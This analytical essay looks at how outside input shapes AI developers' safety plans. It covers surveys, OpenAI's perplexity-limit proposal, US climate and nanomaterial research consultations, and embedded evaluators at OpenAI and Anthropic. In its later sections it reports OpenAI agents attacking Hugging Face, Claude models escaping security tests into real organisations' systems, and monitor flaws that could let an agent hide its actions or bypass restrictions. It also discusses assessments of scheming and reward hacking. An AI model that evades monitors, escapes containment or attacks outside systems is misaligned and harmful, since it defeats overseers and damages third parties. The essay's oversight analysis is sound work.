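The order of these five means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, its score would have fallen to 19.83 and it would have come third. A 3 would have put it last of the five. O'Brien and colleagues advise treating the results as directional. The preference for practical tests and monitoring is more credible, because six of the ten highest-ranked areas involved better evaluation of dangerous capabilities.

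The researchers who ran the survey also had considerable control over its agenda. They took most of their initial list from an existing overview of the field and refined it with about 15 experts. They left out governance research, and they acknowledge that their definition of tractability puts expensive or slow projects at a disadvantage. Respondents could suggest missing areas in a free-text answer, but the ranking did not include these suggestions. The Singapore committee had drawn on the same overview, so the two lists are not fully independent.

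OpenAI's list of dangerous capabilities from April 2025 is a useful comparison, although the company uses it to decide what to watch for, while the other two lists cover what researchers should work on.

| Topic | Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Expert survey, 2025 | OpenAI's list, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Priority | Ranked second, with nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked |
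| Hacking | Priority | Ranked fifth | Tracked |
| Models that deceive or evade their testers | Priority | Ranked third | Under research |
| Interactions among many AI agents | Priority | Consistently ranked high | Not listed |
| Sexual abuse imagery and harm to users' mental health | Priority | Not in the top five | Not listed |

The lists agree on dangers that could kill many people at once. They differ on harms that build up gradually or affect individuals, which would not easily meet OpenAI's requirement that a tracked risk be immediate or irreversible. OpenAI may well work on these problems elsewhere, as it does with persuasion, but commenters who see only the framework would have little reason to raise them.

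A more recent company agenda, Anthropic's October 2026 roadmap, differs from the outside lists in another way. Its alignment section now has only one plan, and much of the rest is about security. In the expert survey, eight areas scored high on importance but low on tractability. Several were in security engineering, such as controlling access to models and protecting data while chips process it. The respondents doubted that $10 million could achieve much in these areas, but a large developer can spend more and test the work on its own systems. So the company's agenda seems to complement the outsiders' priorities, and a consultation that simply asked Anthropic to copy the survey's top five might have made its roadmap worse.

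Outsiders can also supply the structure that companies then fill in, as METR's 2023 proposal showed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits the proposal, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that every policy in its original 2024 study used capability thresholds. But each company could still choose its own thresholds and safeguards, and those choices determine how much the shared structure requires.

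### OpenAI drafts rules for its industry

OpenAI now writes first drafts for other organisations as well. In June 2026 it published a blueprint for a federal law on advanced AI, while Congress and the White House were looking for an approach. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, responded by marking up the company's text. This made its objections easy to follow but kept its comments within OpenAI's outline. In a later proposal for international standards, OpenAI suggested common ways to measure capabilities and report incidents. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reported that the company said these standards would not automatically create licences or compulsory reviews before release. Anyone who wanted such reviews would have to argue for adding them.

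The most ambitious draft began with an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, on 22 November 2026. He proposed that all developers agree on limits to their models' power and stay within them until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He suggested comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word).

Pachocki gave his figures as log-perplexity, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Lower scores are better. If he used natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score about 0.69. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91. A newer model scored about 0.76 and began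 solving open mathematical problems. On the same assumption about logarithms, the three models gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea into a proposal for the industry. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes the proposal's two principles. Altman and Brockman propose that developers agree on how far AI may surpass human capabilities, and adjust that limit as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also propose that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what their models do.

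OpenAI had good reasons to write this draft itself. Nobody else could have published its internal measurements, and Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them would help competitors. OpenAI had also recently acted alone when it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. OpenAI therefore has a commercial interest in the outcome, because shared limits would stop rivals from gaining ground while it was being cautious.

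The proposal also shows why commenters may find it hard to correct a developer's draft. The test data come from OpenAI's private codebase, so other companies cannot repeat the measurements on their own models. Pachocki himself also pointed out that developers train and test their models on different data, that perplexity does not correspond directly to the tasks a model can do, and that nobody knows the lowest achievable perplexity. Letting a model reason step by step increases its abilities without lowering its perplexity, so a developer could stay within a limit based on perplexity alone while making its models more dangerous. This may be why OpenAI wants to use other evaluations as well.

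Outsiders could propose a different measure, such as the length of task a model can complete unaided, or ask an independent body to hold a common test set. But they would first have to persuade developers to move away from a measure for which OpenAI has already published figures. The range from 0.70 to 0.68 could also become an anchor if negotiators start to treat the point where OpenAI expects new abilities as the natural place for a limit.

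However, OpenAI has not proposed the most important number. Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). Other developers, governments and independent researchers can still propose one before OpenAI does.

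## What have public consultations on research strategy achieved?

Government agencies, like AI developers, usually write the first draft of their own plans, but agencies are more likely to publish the draft as well as the final version, so outsiders can check what changed. The US federal government published both versions of two research plans, one for climate science, revised in 2003, and one for the safety of nanomaterials, revised in 2011. Reviewers found that the written climate plan improved a great deal, but that funding did not change to match its new priorities. Public comments changed the nanomaterials plan very little, although an earlier expert review may have influenced the draft.

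### The consultation on the climate plan

The US Climate Change Science Program was set up in February 2002 to coordinate the climate research of 13 federal agencies. It combined a research programme that had been running for about a decade with a new initiative meant to give decision makers useful results within two to four years. According to its final plan (U.S. Climate Change Science Program, 2003), scientists and managers from the agencies wrote the text. They published a draft for discussion on 11 November 2002.

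Three weeks later the programme held a three-day workshop in Washington. *Development of the CCSP Strategic Plan*, the U.S. Climate Change Science Program's own account, puts attendance at 1,300, from 47 states and 36 countries. Hundreds of people also sent written comments, totalling nearly 900 pages. In January 2003 the programme posted them on its page for the draft, *Strategic Plan for the Climate Change Science Program* (2002).

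The programme also asked for an independent review by the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. According to the National Academies, the programme made the request on 17 September 2002, almost two months before the draft was public. It asked the Council to review both the draft and the final plan, and to judge how well the programme had sought outside views. The drafters therefore knew before publishing the draft that the reviewers would later check how the final plan had dealt with their advice.

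### What the reviewers asked for and what they got

A committee of 17 experts in the natural and social sciences reviewed the draft in the National Research Council's *Planning Climate and Global Change Research* (February 2003). The committee called the draft a good start and praised its new emphasis on helping decision makers. But it found that the draft lacked most of the basic elements of a strategic plan, including a guiding vision, achievable goals, clear timetables and a management plan. The draft also listed many activities without indicating which were more important.

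The committee also criticised the draft for proposing no research into the costs and benefits of climate change or of possible responses to it, and for neglecting consumption and institutions as causes. It thought the draft's aim of fully understanding how clouds amplify or dampen warming within two to four years was probably unrealistic.

The programme published its revised plan on 24 July 2003, about five months after the review. The committee then compared the two versions in the National Research Council's *Implementing Climate and Global Change Research* (2004), which lists many of the earlier recommendations beside the changes the programme made.

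| Recommendation of 2003 | Change in the revised plan | What the committee still found missing |
|---|---|---|
| State a vision, goals and priorities | One vision, five goals and a list of criteria for setting priorities | How the priorities would affect budgets; objective measures of progress |
| Explain how the old programme and the new initiative fit together | Presented them as a single programme | Nothing important |
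| Cover interactions between climate and other global changes | A new chapter on links between fields; new research questions on land use and ecosystems | Stronger links between research on impacts and research on climate and land use |
| Say which agency is responsible for what | A general description of each agency's focus | An agency responsible for each specific objective |
| Plan for the researchers the programme would need | Mentions in three chapters | A discussion covering the whole programme |
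| Set up a standing body of independent advisers | Declined, with reasons | The body itself |

The committee judged the revised plan "much improved" and did not ask for another major revision. The National Research Council wrote in its summary that the way the programme sought and answered comments "set a high standard for government research programs".

The plan had improved, but parts of the new text were hard to use. It now gave dates for 211 research results, with 29 due within two years, 108 in two to four years and 74 later. Many of these results were described only in terms like "greater understanding", and the committee asked whether a progress report would count as success. It also thought many of the early dates were too soon for significant progress unless the work was already under way.

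The programme responded fairly well to the recommendation it rejected. According to the National Research Council, the programme said in its revised plan that it had considered a standing advisory body but preferred a mix of workshops, working groups and periodic outside reviews. It also promised to keep the idea under consideration. Commenters could therefore see that the programme had read the proposal, and could judge its reasons for rejecting it.

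The committee did not accept those reasons. Senior political appointees helped manage the programme, and the committee feared that political considerations could influence the priorities or the scientific results, or that people would believe they had. It still preferred a standing body, but in its formal recommendation in 2004 it asked only for "a mechanism for independent oversight", which gave the programme more choice about the form of oversight. Reviewers who return for a second review may also adjust to what the sponsor is willing to do.

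This comparison has two weaknesses as evidence of influence. First, the committee was checking whether the programme had followed the committee's own advice, so it had some reason to be pleased with the result. Second, the comparison covers only the committee's recommendations. It does not show what happened to the 900 pages of other comments, even though the programme said that outside comments had played an important role. Some of those comments probably made the same points as the committee, and others may have had no effect.

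The programme might also have made some of the changes anyway. The discussion draft obviously needed a vision and a timetable, and the agencies could have planned to add them later. The two new research questions are better evidence of the consultation's influence, because they match a specific request to study how climate change interacts with other changes.

### Whether the money followed

A research plan matters mainly if it changes what researchers do, which usually requires changing what the agencies fund. The committee's first review already contained a warning about funding. Shortly before the review came out, the president asked Congress for $1,749 million for the programme in the 2004 fiscal year, up about 0.1% from the previous year's request of $1,747 million, although the plan had a much wider scope.

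Within the total, the request for the new initiative rose from $40 million to $182 million. The total rose by only $2 million, so the other $140 million had to come from elsewhere in the programme. The committee thought the programme had either cut older research or relabelled some of it. This shift can't have been a response to the review, because the committee had finished its draft report before the request appeared.

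When the committee returned to the plan in 2004, it could not fully assess whether there was enough money, because the programme had not given it information about future budgets. It still concluded that the existing budget appeared unable to support everything in the plan. The established fields had a record of funding, but many of the new ones had no clear budget line or responsible agency. After hearing from agency representatives, the committee described an "enormous gulf" between the plan's goals for decision support and social research and what was likely to happen.

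Social research is the best example to follow over time because the reviewers returned to it repeatedly. In 2003, the committee asked the programme to strengthen its research on the human and economic side of climate change. The programme agreed and made studying the effects on ecosystems and human societies one of its five main goals. In 2004, the committee welcomed this change but found the work less developed than the research on the climate itself. For example, the chapter on observations had only one paragraph on social, economic and health data.

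Three years later, a different committee examined the results in the National Research Council's *Evaluating Progress of the U.S. CCSP*. It found that spending on this kind of research was still only $25 million to $30 million a year, or between 1.5% and 1.8% of the programme's annual budget of about $1.7 billion. In February 2009, Legal Planet's *More (and better) climate adaptation research needed* reported on another study by the Council, which found that the programme still concentrated too much on natural science and had a "paucity of social science research".

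The reviewers secured a prominent place for social research in the plan, but six years after their first request they still had not got the research itself. Comparing only the draft with the final text would have made this recommendation look like a success.

The 2007 evaluation attributed much of the problem to how the programme was run. Its director could set priorities but could not move money between agencies, and many of the officials who planned the research had little control over budgets. Progress was most likely when an agency's priorities already matched the programme's. Few social scientists held senior positions in the agencies, and their research community was too small to have much power to push for a larger share.

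The first committee had seen this coming. In 2004, it described four ways of managing the money:

- Congress and the president could put a single agency in charge.
- They could give the programme's central office a significant budget of its own.
- The agencies could submit a joint budget to the White House budget office, which would be able to recommend changes.
- The programme could make recommendations to a group of senior officials from the agencies.

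The last was already in the plan. Its advantage was that people who knew the science would make the recommendations, but the committee warned that 13 agencies would struggle to agree on changes. The committee asked the programme to consider new approaches to funding. By 2007 the director still had no authority over the agencies' budgets.

Decisions made elsewhere also hurt other parts of the plan. The revised plan had called for major improvements in climate observation, as the committee had also recommended. By 2007, the government had cancelled or seriously delayed several satellites, and according to the evaluation, the loss of satellite sensors was perhaps the greatest threat to the programme's future. The plan had also promised 21 reports summarising the science for decision makers. One, on temperature trends, had influenced the 2007 international climate assessment, but 19 others due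 by then were still in production.

Natural scientists made good progress over the same period in documenting recent climate change and separating human from natural causes. But their fields had money and experienced researchers before the consultation, so this progress is weak evidence of what the consultation added.

One lasting effect of the consultation, which a comparison of budgets would miss, was that later reviewers could much more easily see where the programme had failed. The 2002 draft had no coherent set of goals against which anyone could measure the programme. The first reviewers insisted on goals, and the final plan had five, along with 33 research questions. The 2007 evaluators scored the programme's progress on each question.

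### A strategy for research on nanomaterials

Nanomaterials have structures measured in billionths of a metre and can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. The US government coordinates its research on them through the National Nanotechnology Initiative. In 2006, the initiative published a list of 75 research needs about possible harm to people and the environment. It reduced the list to 25 in 2007, invited comments, and published a research strategy in February 2008.

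The initiative asked the National Research Council to review the strategy only after publishing it. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Federal Strategy*, which appeared in December 2008, concluded that the document should not be considered a strategy. The document had no clear goals, gave no estimate of the money needed, and made nobody accountable if it failed. Its search for gaps was based on research the agencies had funded in 2006, but most of the 246 projects listed either dealt with basic science not explicitly related to risk or aimed to develop new uses of nanotechnology.

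The reviewers' explanation applies to sponsor-drafted plans in general. An agency writing its own research strategy tends to ask what it can do with its existing capabilities instead of the more useful question of what research it should be doing, so the plan becomes a justification of current work. The strategy even argued in one passage that the government should not fill gaps in research needed for regulation at the expense of basic research.

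They also criticised the consultation, writing that the strategy had been constructed "in a federal vacuum", with essentially no contribution from industry, campaign groups, local government or other countries. They knew that the two earlier documents had been open to public comment, but did not consider that the same as actively engaging people.

The agencies disputed the claim about outside input. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Response to the National Research Council Review* (January 2009) called it one of the report's "most glaring errors". The response listed technical workshops held between 2003 and 2005, a joint list of research needs from the chemical and semiconductor industries, a public meeting in January 2007 and a comment period that stayed open for several months afterwards. The agencies asked the reviewers to delete the sentence about the vacuum or to say only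 that they considered the input inadequate.

The agencies had consulted people, as they said, and the reviewers' sentence was too strong. But a list of meetings does not show what anyone did with the advice. The initiative said it had received many useful comments and used them in the strategy. A public record of how it responded to the comments would have let outsiders check this, and might have settled much of the argument. The reviewers kept the phrase in their published chapter despite the comments on their draft.

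The two sides also disagreed about what the review was for. The initiative had asked five fairly narrow questions, such as whether the research priorities were appropriate and whether the timing was right. It said that the document was never meant to be a detailed plan with milestones, and that changes to its budgetary authority were outside the agreed scope. The Council's committee went further than the agencies wanted, and its biggest criticisms concerned matters it had not been asked about. OpenAI set limits similar to the initiative's when it asked for comments on its gpt-oss tests, and METR did not assess whether the company should release the model.

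### The revision of 2011

The initiative soon became more conciliatory. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Statement in Response to NRC Report* (February 2009) described the recommendations as substantial and important. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell (2011), the agencies then held four public workshops and published a new draft in December 2010. The draft partly responded to the Council's review and to advice from the president's council of science advisers.

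The new draft included at least one thing the reviewers had found missing in 2008, a statement of the future the research was supposed to bring about. The review may well have prompted this addition, although the agencies had also received advice from others by then.

The public could comment from 1 December 2010 to 21 January 2011, including a 15-day extension. The agencies asked for comments of about one page, or 4,000 characters (Federal Register, 2011). That is enough space for a correction or one proposal, but hardly enough to argue for a different strategy.

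The final strategy appeared on 20 October 2011. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Key Concepts in the 2011 NNI EHS Research Strategy* (2011) listed industry, academics, health campaigners and the general public among the contributors. The strategy stated that the agencies had updated it in response to comments "where appropriate", but did not identify which parts they had changed.

The 2020 Science blog post *New US federal strategy for nanotechnology safety research released* (2011) compared the draft and final text of the strategy and found extremely few differences, even fewer of them substantive. The main exception was the chapter on assessing and managing risk, where the agencies had substantially revised the list of research needs. Many of the other changes were small, such as reordering the vision to mention benefits to the environment before benefits to people.

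The blog also lists 17 of the comments from Günter Oberdörster, a respected expert in the field who cited specific pages and lines, with the response to each. The responses fall into four groups.

| What happened to the comment | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agencies changed or clarified the text on that point | 3 | They corrected the definition of a nanoparticle |
| They dealt with part of it | 2 | They stopped calling the nose a "non-traditional" route into the body in one passage but not in a later one |
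| They rewrote the whole section | 1 | He had asked them to reverse two lines on assessing risk |
| No visible response | 11 | He had asked for milestones for the work on data and modelling |

By this count, 11 of the 17 comments, or 65%, had no visible effect. The figure is slightly unfair to the agencies because some comments overlap. Oberdörster argued several times that researchers should check laboratory-dish tests against results in living animals. The agencies added one new research need on how well the two kinds of result correlate. If that also answers three of his later comments, the number with no visible effect falls to 8. But in one of those three, he wrote that merely pointing to a correlation was not strong enough.

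2020 Science concluded that the agencies had paid minimal attention to the comments and dealt only with the easiest ones. This is one person's reading of one commenter, and the blog admits that it probably missed some changes. It also called the strategy reasonably good for a government document, so the agencies may have left much of the text alone because it did not need changing. They could have said so, but the federal government did not usually reply to such comments. The blog suggested that the government should either reply to people or stop asking for their comments.

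Neither round of review settled whether anyone would have authority over the agencies' safety research. In 2008, the Council's reviewers complained that no central figure had authority over the money for it. The 2011 strategy announced a coordinator, as the president's science advisers had recommended. Oberdörster asked whether this person would have any power to direct the agencies, since assisting them might not be enough. The agencies clarified the coordinator's role but, according to the blog, did not address Oberdörster's point. The final text still described someone who would "assist agencies".

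### Which features went with real change

The two consultations differed most in their timing. The climate programme asked for an expert review while its plan was still a draft, and published a much better version within months. The nanotechnology agencies asked for one after publishing their strategy. They first defended the document, and published a revised version almost three years after the review. By the time they asked the public to comment on the new draft, they had already held their workshops and considered the experts' advice, so they had probably already made many of the changes they could make.

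The climate programme also arranged for the same reviewers to return. This gave the drafters a reason to answer every major recommendation, including the one they refused, because the reviewers would have noted any omission in their second report. The nanotechnology agencies could not have expected anyone to compare their texts line by line. METR used the same method as the climate reviewers, on a smaller scale, when it twice reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6.

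The form of the advice may also have helped. The climate committee put its criticisms into a short list of recommendations, with reasons, in a single report. A programme can answer such a list one item at a time. Answering 900 pages from hundreds of people, many of whom probably contradicted one another, would be much harder.

However, two cases are too few to show which of these features caused the better result. The climate plan got more attention from politicians. Its reviewers also liked the draft from the start, whereas the nanotechnology reviewers rejected the basic approach, and friendly criticism is easier to respond to gracefully. The assessments also came from different kinds of sources, a committee of experts for the climate plan and a single blogger for the final changes to the nanotechnology strategy.

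Neither consultation gave anyone new authority over spending. The agencies added goals, research questions and a coordinator, but critics of both plans had said someone would need the power to decide what the agencies spent. That was partly outside the drafters' control, since Congress funds each agency separately. The nanotechnology initiative acknowledged this limit when it told the reviewers that their recommendations should be consistent with the agencies' legal authority.

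### How far the comparison applies to AI companies

An AI developer should find it easier to act on advice about research than the climate programme did, because its chief executive can move staff and money between projects and the programme's director could not. If the company accepts that a neglected problem deserves more work, it could start the next month, and it has fewer excuses if it does nothing.

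Outsiders would find it harder to tell whether Anthropic had acted on a suggestion for its safety roadmap, though. The weakness of the climate programme's social research became obvious because reviewers could quantify the spending, and even they couldn't readily get detailed budget information. If Anthropic accepted a critic's suggestion and assigned one part-time researcher to it, the published roadmap might look the same as if it had assigned a large team.

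The speed of AI development is another difficulty. The climate consultation ran from November 2002 to the second review in 2004 and covered a ten-year plan. Anthropic revised its roadmap repeatedly in 2026 alone, so a reviewer returning after a year would be comparing the advice with a very different document. A two-stage review of a roadmap would probably have to be done in weeks, as METR's was, and cover only the most important goals.

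Research plans are also an easy case for consultation, since neither of the American plans restricted what anyone could sell. They are a reasonable guide to how a developer might treat comments on its research agenda, but a much weaker guide to how it might treat advice that would delay a profitable model. If agencies did not follow through on recommendations that only required dividing research money differently, a company may be even less willing to act on one that reduces its income.

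Like AI developers, the nanotechnology agencies were both promoting a technology and studying its dangers. The Council's reviewers thought this could look like a conflict of interest. They pointed out that Congress had dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power in 1974 by splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission and giving regulation to a separate body. More comments on the commission's plans would not have removed the conflict.

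Finally, government staff wrote the first draft in both cases, and the public could only react to it. Some consultations instead begin by asking patients or members of the public which questions researchers should study. This approach could give outsiders more control over the agenda, but the organisers would still have to merge and rank the questions, and somebody would have to pay for the research.

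## Does working inside the company give outside researchers more influence?

Readers can judge whether a published safety plan is clear and requires enough of the developer, but it is harder for them to judge whether the plan fits the facts, because developers rarely publish what behaviour their training rewards, how often their models have misbehaved, or what their staff disagree about. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to let a few outside researchers see some of this from inside. The researchers have found security faults that would have been very hard to find from outside, and one of their findings is directly relevant to a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). But the developers still decide much of what the researchers may examine, and OpenAI decides more of it than Anthropic does.

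Outsiders miss the evidence from unreleased models. METR spent about 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Anthropic had already estimated, in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, that progress was 1.7 times as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR arrived at 1.9 because it could include results from unreleased models. The two figures are close, but someone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, with no lasting acceleration, as thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI).

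METR also seems to have changed its own opinion because of what it saw. According to thezvi, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had predicted acceleration by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested models remotely. In November 2025, OpenAI described a practice, dating back to GPT-4, of letting independent teams test early versions of a model before release. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could query the model over the internet and read its raw chain of thought, but it relied on OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire to learn about the company's own practices. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve what METR published. Earlier in the year, four companies had given METR private information about how they used and monitored AI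 internally, and each approved which of its non-public information could appear in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

### Two short visits to OpenAI

OpenAI let two METR employees and one Redwood researcher investigate after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that they initially had only two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days. The three researchers therefore had at most 18 working days between them to investigate an attack that lasted several days and that hundreds of agents eventually joined.

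The investigators had far more material than they could read, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis, though they considered them significantly less reliable than human researchers. Greenblatt, who took part, wrote that the agents' results often lacked key details or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. The investigators still gave the public its first independent account of how the agents they were investigating had communicated and cooperated. But the example shows that outsiders also need time and staff to make use of access.

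METR and Redwood were also running a planned exercise at OpenAI at about the same time, from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents for misbehaviour. The researchers could read source code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but they used OpenAI devices that never left the building, and OpenAI employees accompanied them.

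The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using, and that the findings had helped it strengthen those safeguards as it expanded the system.

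This is one of the clearer cases of outsiders changing what a developer does, because they found specific faults and OpenAI says it repaired them. However, METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. The public can check little because OpenAI received a 61-page report and everyone else got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, the evaluators said the exercise was never meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public.

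### Promises and proposals

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He also proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would follow, giving evaluators what he called "employee-like access".

Ten days later, OpenAI published a document on what it wanted outside assessors to do. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with external safety experts, wrote it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the document breaks a safety case into safety claims. Each claim consists of a specific, testable statement about a model, along with the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits.

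OpenAI wanted assessors to check whether the evidence supports a safety case and whether the team had followed the case's conditions. It also wanted them to check whether training rewards deception, attempts to get around restrictions, or "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. OpenAI's document set out seven principles for the work. Developers would get time to fix problems before assessors published them, and could request redactions.

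Under this scheme, an outside researcher mainly tests the company's statements. OpenAI also wrote that assessors should be able to challenge its assumptions and identify risks it had missed, which leaves room for criticism of the plan itself. But a researcher who thought OpenAI should not train a particular model would have to express that objection as a doubt about one of its safety claims.

In its own draft, written in October, METR proposed an assessment that would survey misalignment broadly and try to establish the worst outcomes a developer's agents could plausibly cause. To run independent experiments on unreleased models, METR wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones notes that this included training code and the company's simulation tools. METR also suggested that people investigating incidents read transcripts,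 interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

An assessor who follows OpenAI's document starts with the company's account of why a model is safe and looks for errors in it. METR wanted to start with the models' behaviour instead and find out what could go wrong, including problems nobody had made a claim about.

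### The dismissals at OpenAI

Access to employees is useful only if they feel free to talk. That became less certain in early October, when news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) confirms the dismissals and quotes the company as saying the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported a more specific allegation from unnamed sources, that the researchers had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

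Only Korbak said that OpenAI dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, wrote in a statement published in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) that the company gave him this reason verbally, without details, and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

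OpenAI denied that it had dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns, and said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also said it agreed with the recommendations in the three researchers' open letter, which included continuing to work with outside evaluators. Without the details, outsiders cannot tell whether the three broke a reasonable rule. But an OpenAI employee who read about the case would have good reason to be careful around an evaluator, even if the company was in the right.

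### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in mid-October. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds details to the terms described earlier. The six researchers have company laptops, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR may assess Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic has a limited right to redact information such as model architecture from the results, but METR can say what kind of information is missing and whether it thought the redaction was justified.

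This is the highest of three levels of outside assessment that Anthropic is creating. At the lowest level, groups such as SecureBio review narrow topics and need the company's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. When Anthropic announced the system, METR was the only evaluator at the top level. Anthropic had earlier, however, named Accenture, a consultancy that was already a business partner, as its first embedded evaluator.

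The main doubt about this arrangement is whether six people are enough. Anthropic compared them to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice behind them. He expects the six to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports, and to leave some things unreviewed. He still prefers the arrangement to having none.

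METR cannot easily send more people. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it is struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR has also been investigating incidents in which Claude models got out of Anthropic's security tests and into the systems of real organisations, and now has work at OpenAI too.

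### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models scheme against their developers. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems, and discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible.

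The terms differ a good deal between the four.

| Assessor | Subject of the first phase | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people inside OpenAI for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is only preliminarily agreed |
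| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI; a follow-on of about eight weeks intended for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; Goodfire also publishes what it learns |

Apollo has the most detailed assignment. thezvi, who quotes the announcements at length, lists four claims it will assess:

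- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert human control.
- Thorough testing does not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

Apollo will publish its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, even if that information is evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge.

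Stricter rules apply to information from employees. OpenAI approves a list of people the assessors may talk to. The assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

Suppose an engineer on the approved list mentions that a team ignored several warnings from the monitoring system. Apollo could look for the warnings in the records and publish what it found. If it found no record, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but it could not tell readers what the engineer had said.

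The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or pass on gossip. But it is least helpful for the information outsiders most need from employees, such as an account of a disagreement that nobody wrote down. An employee outside the approved list who wanted to report a problem would also have to accept that OpenAI would hear about the contact before the assessor could properly discuss the problem with them.

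### Who chose the questions

An assessor who chooses the questions may find a problem that the company has overlooked or would prefer not to discuss. If the company chooses them, even an honest assessor can report only on what the company thought worth asking about.

OpenAI and each assessor agreed on a scope before the work began, so neither side chose the questions alone. Apollo Research probably had some influence over its scope, because its *Scheming research* page lists an earlier paper calling for outside assessments of training runs. Goodfire's assignment is closest to ordinary technical support. Its findings are meant mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety, and thezvi compares the assignment to contract work. That may be why Goodfire's work could change OpenAI's practice quickly but give the public little information about whether the company's safety claims are true.

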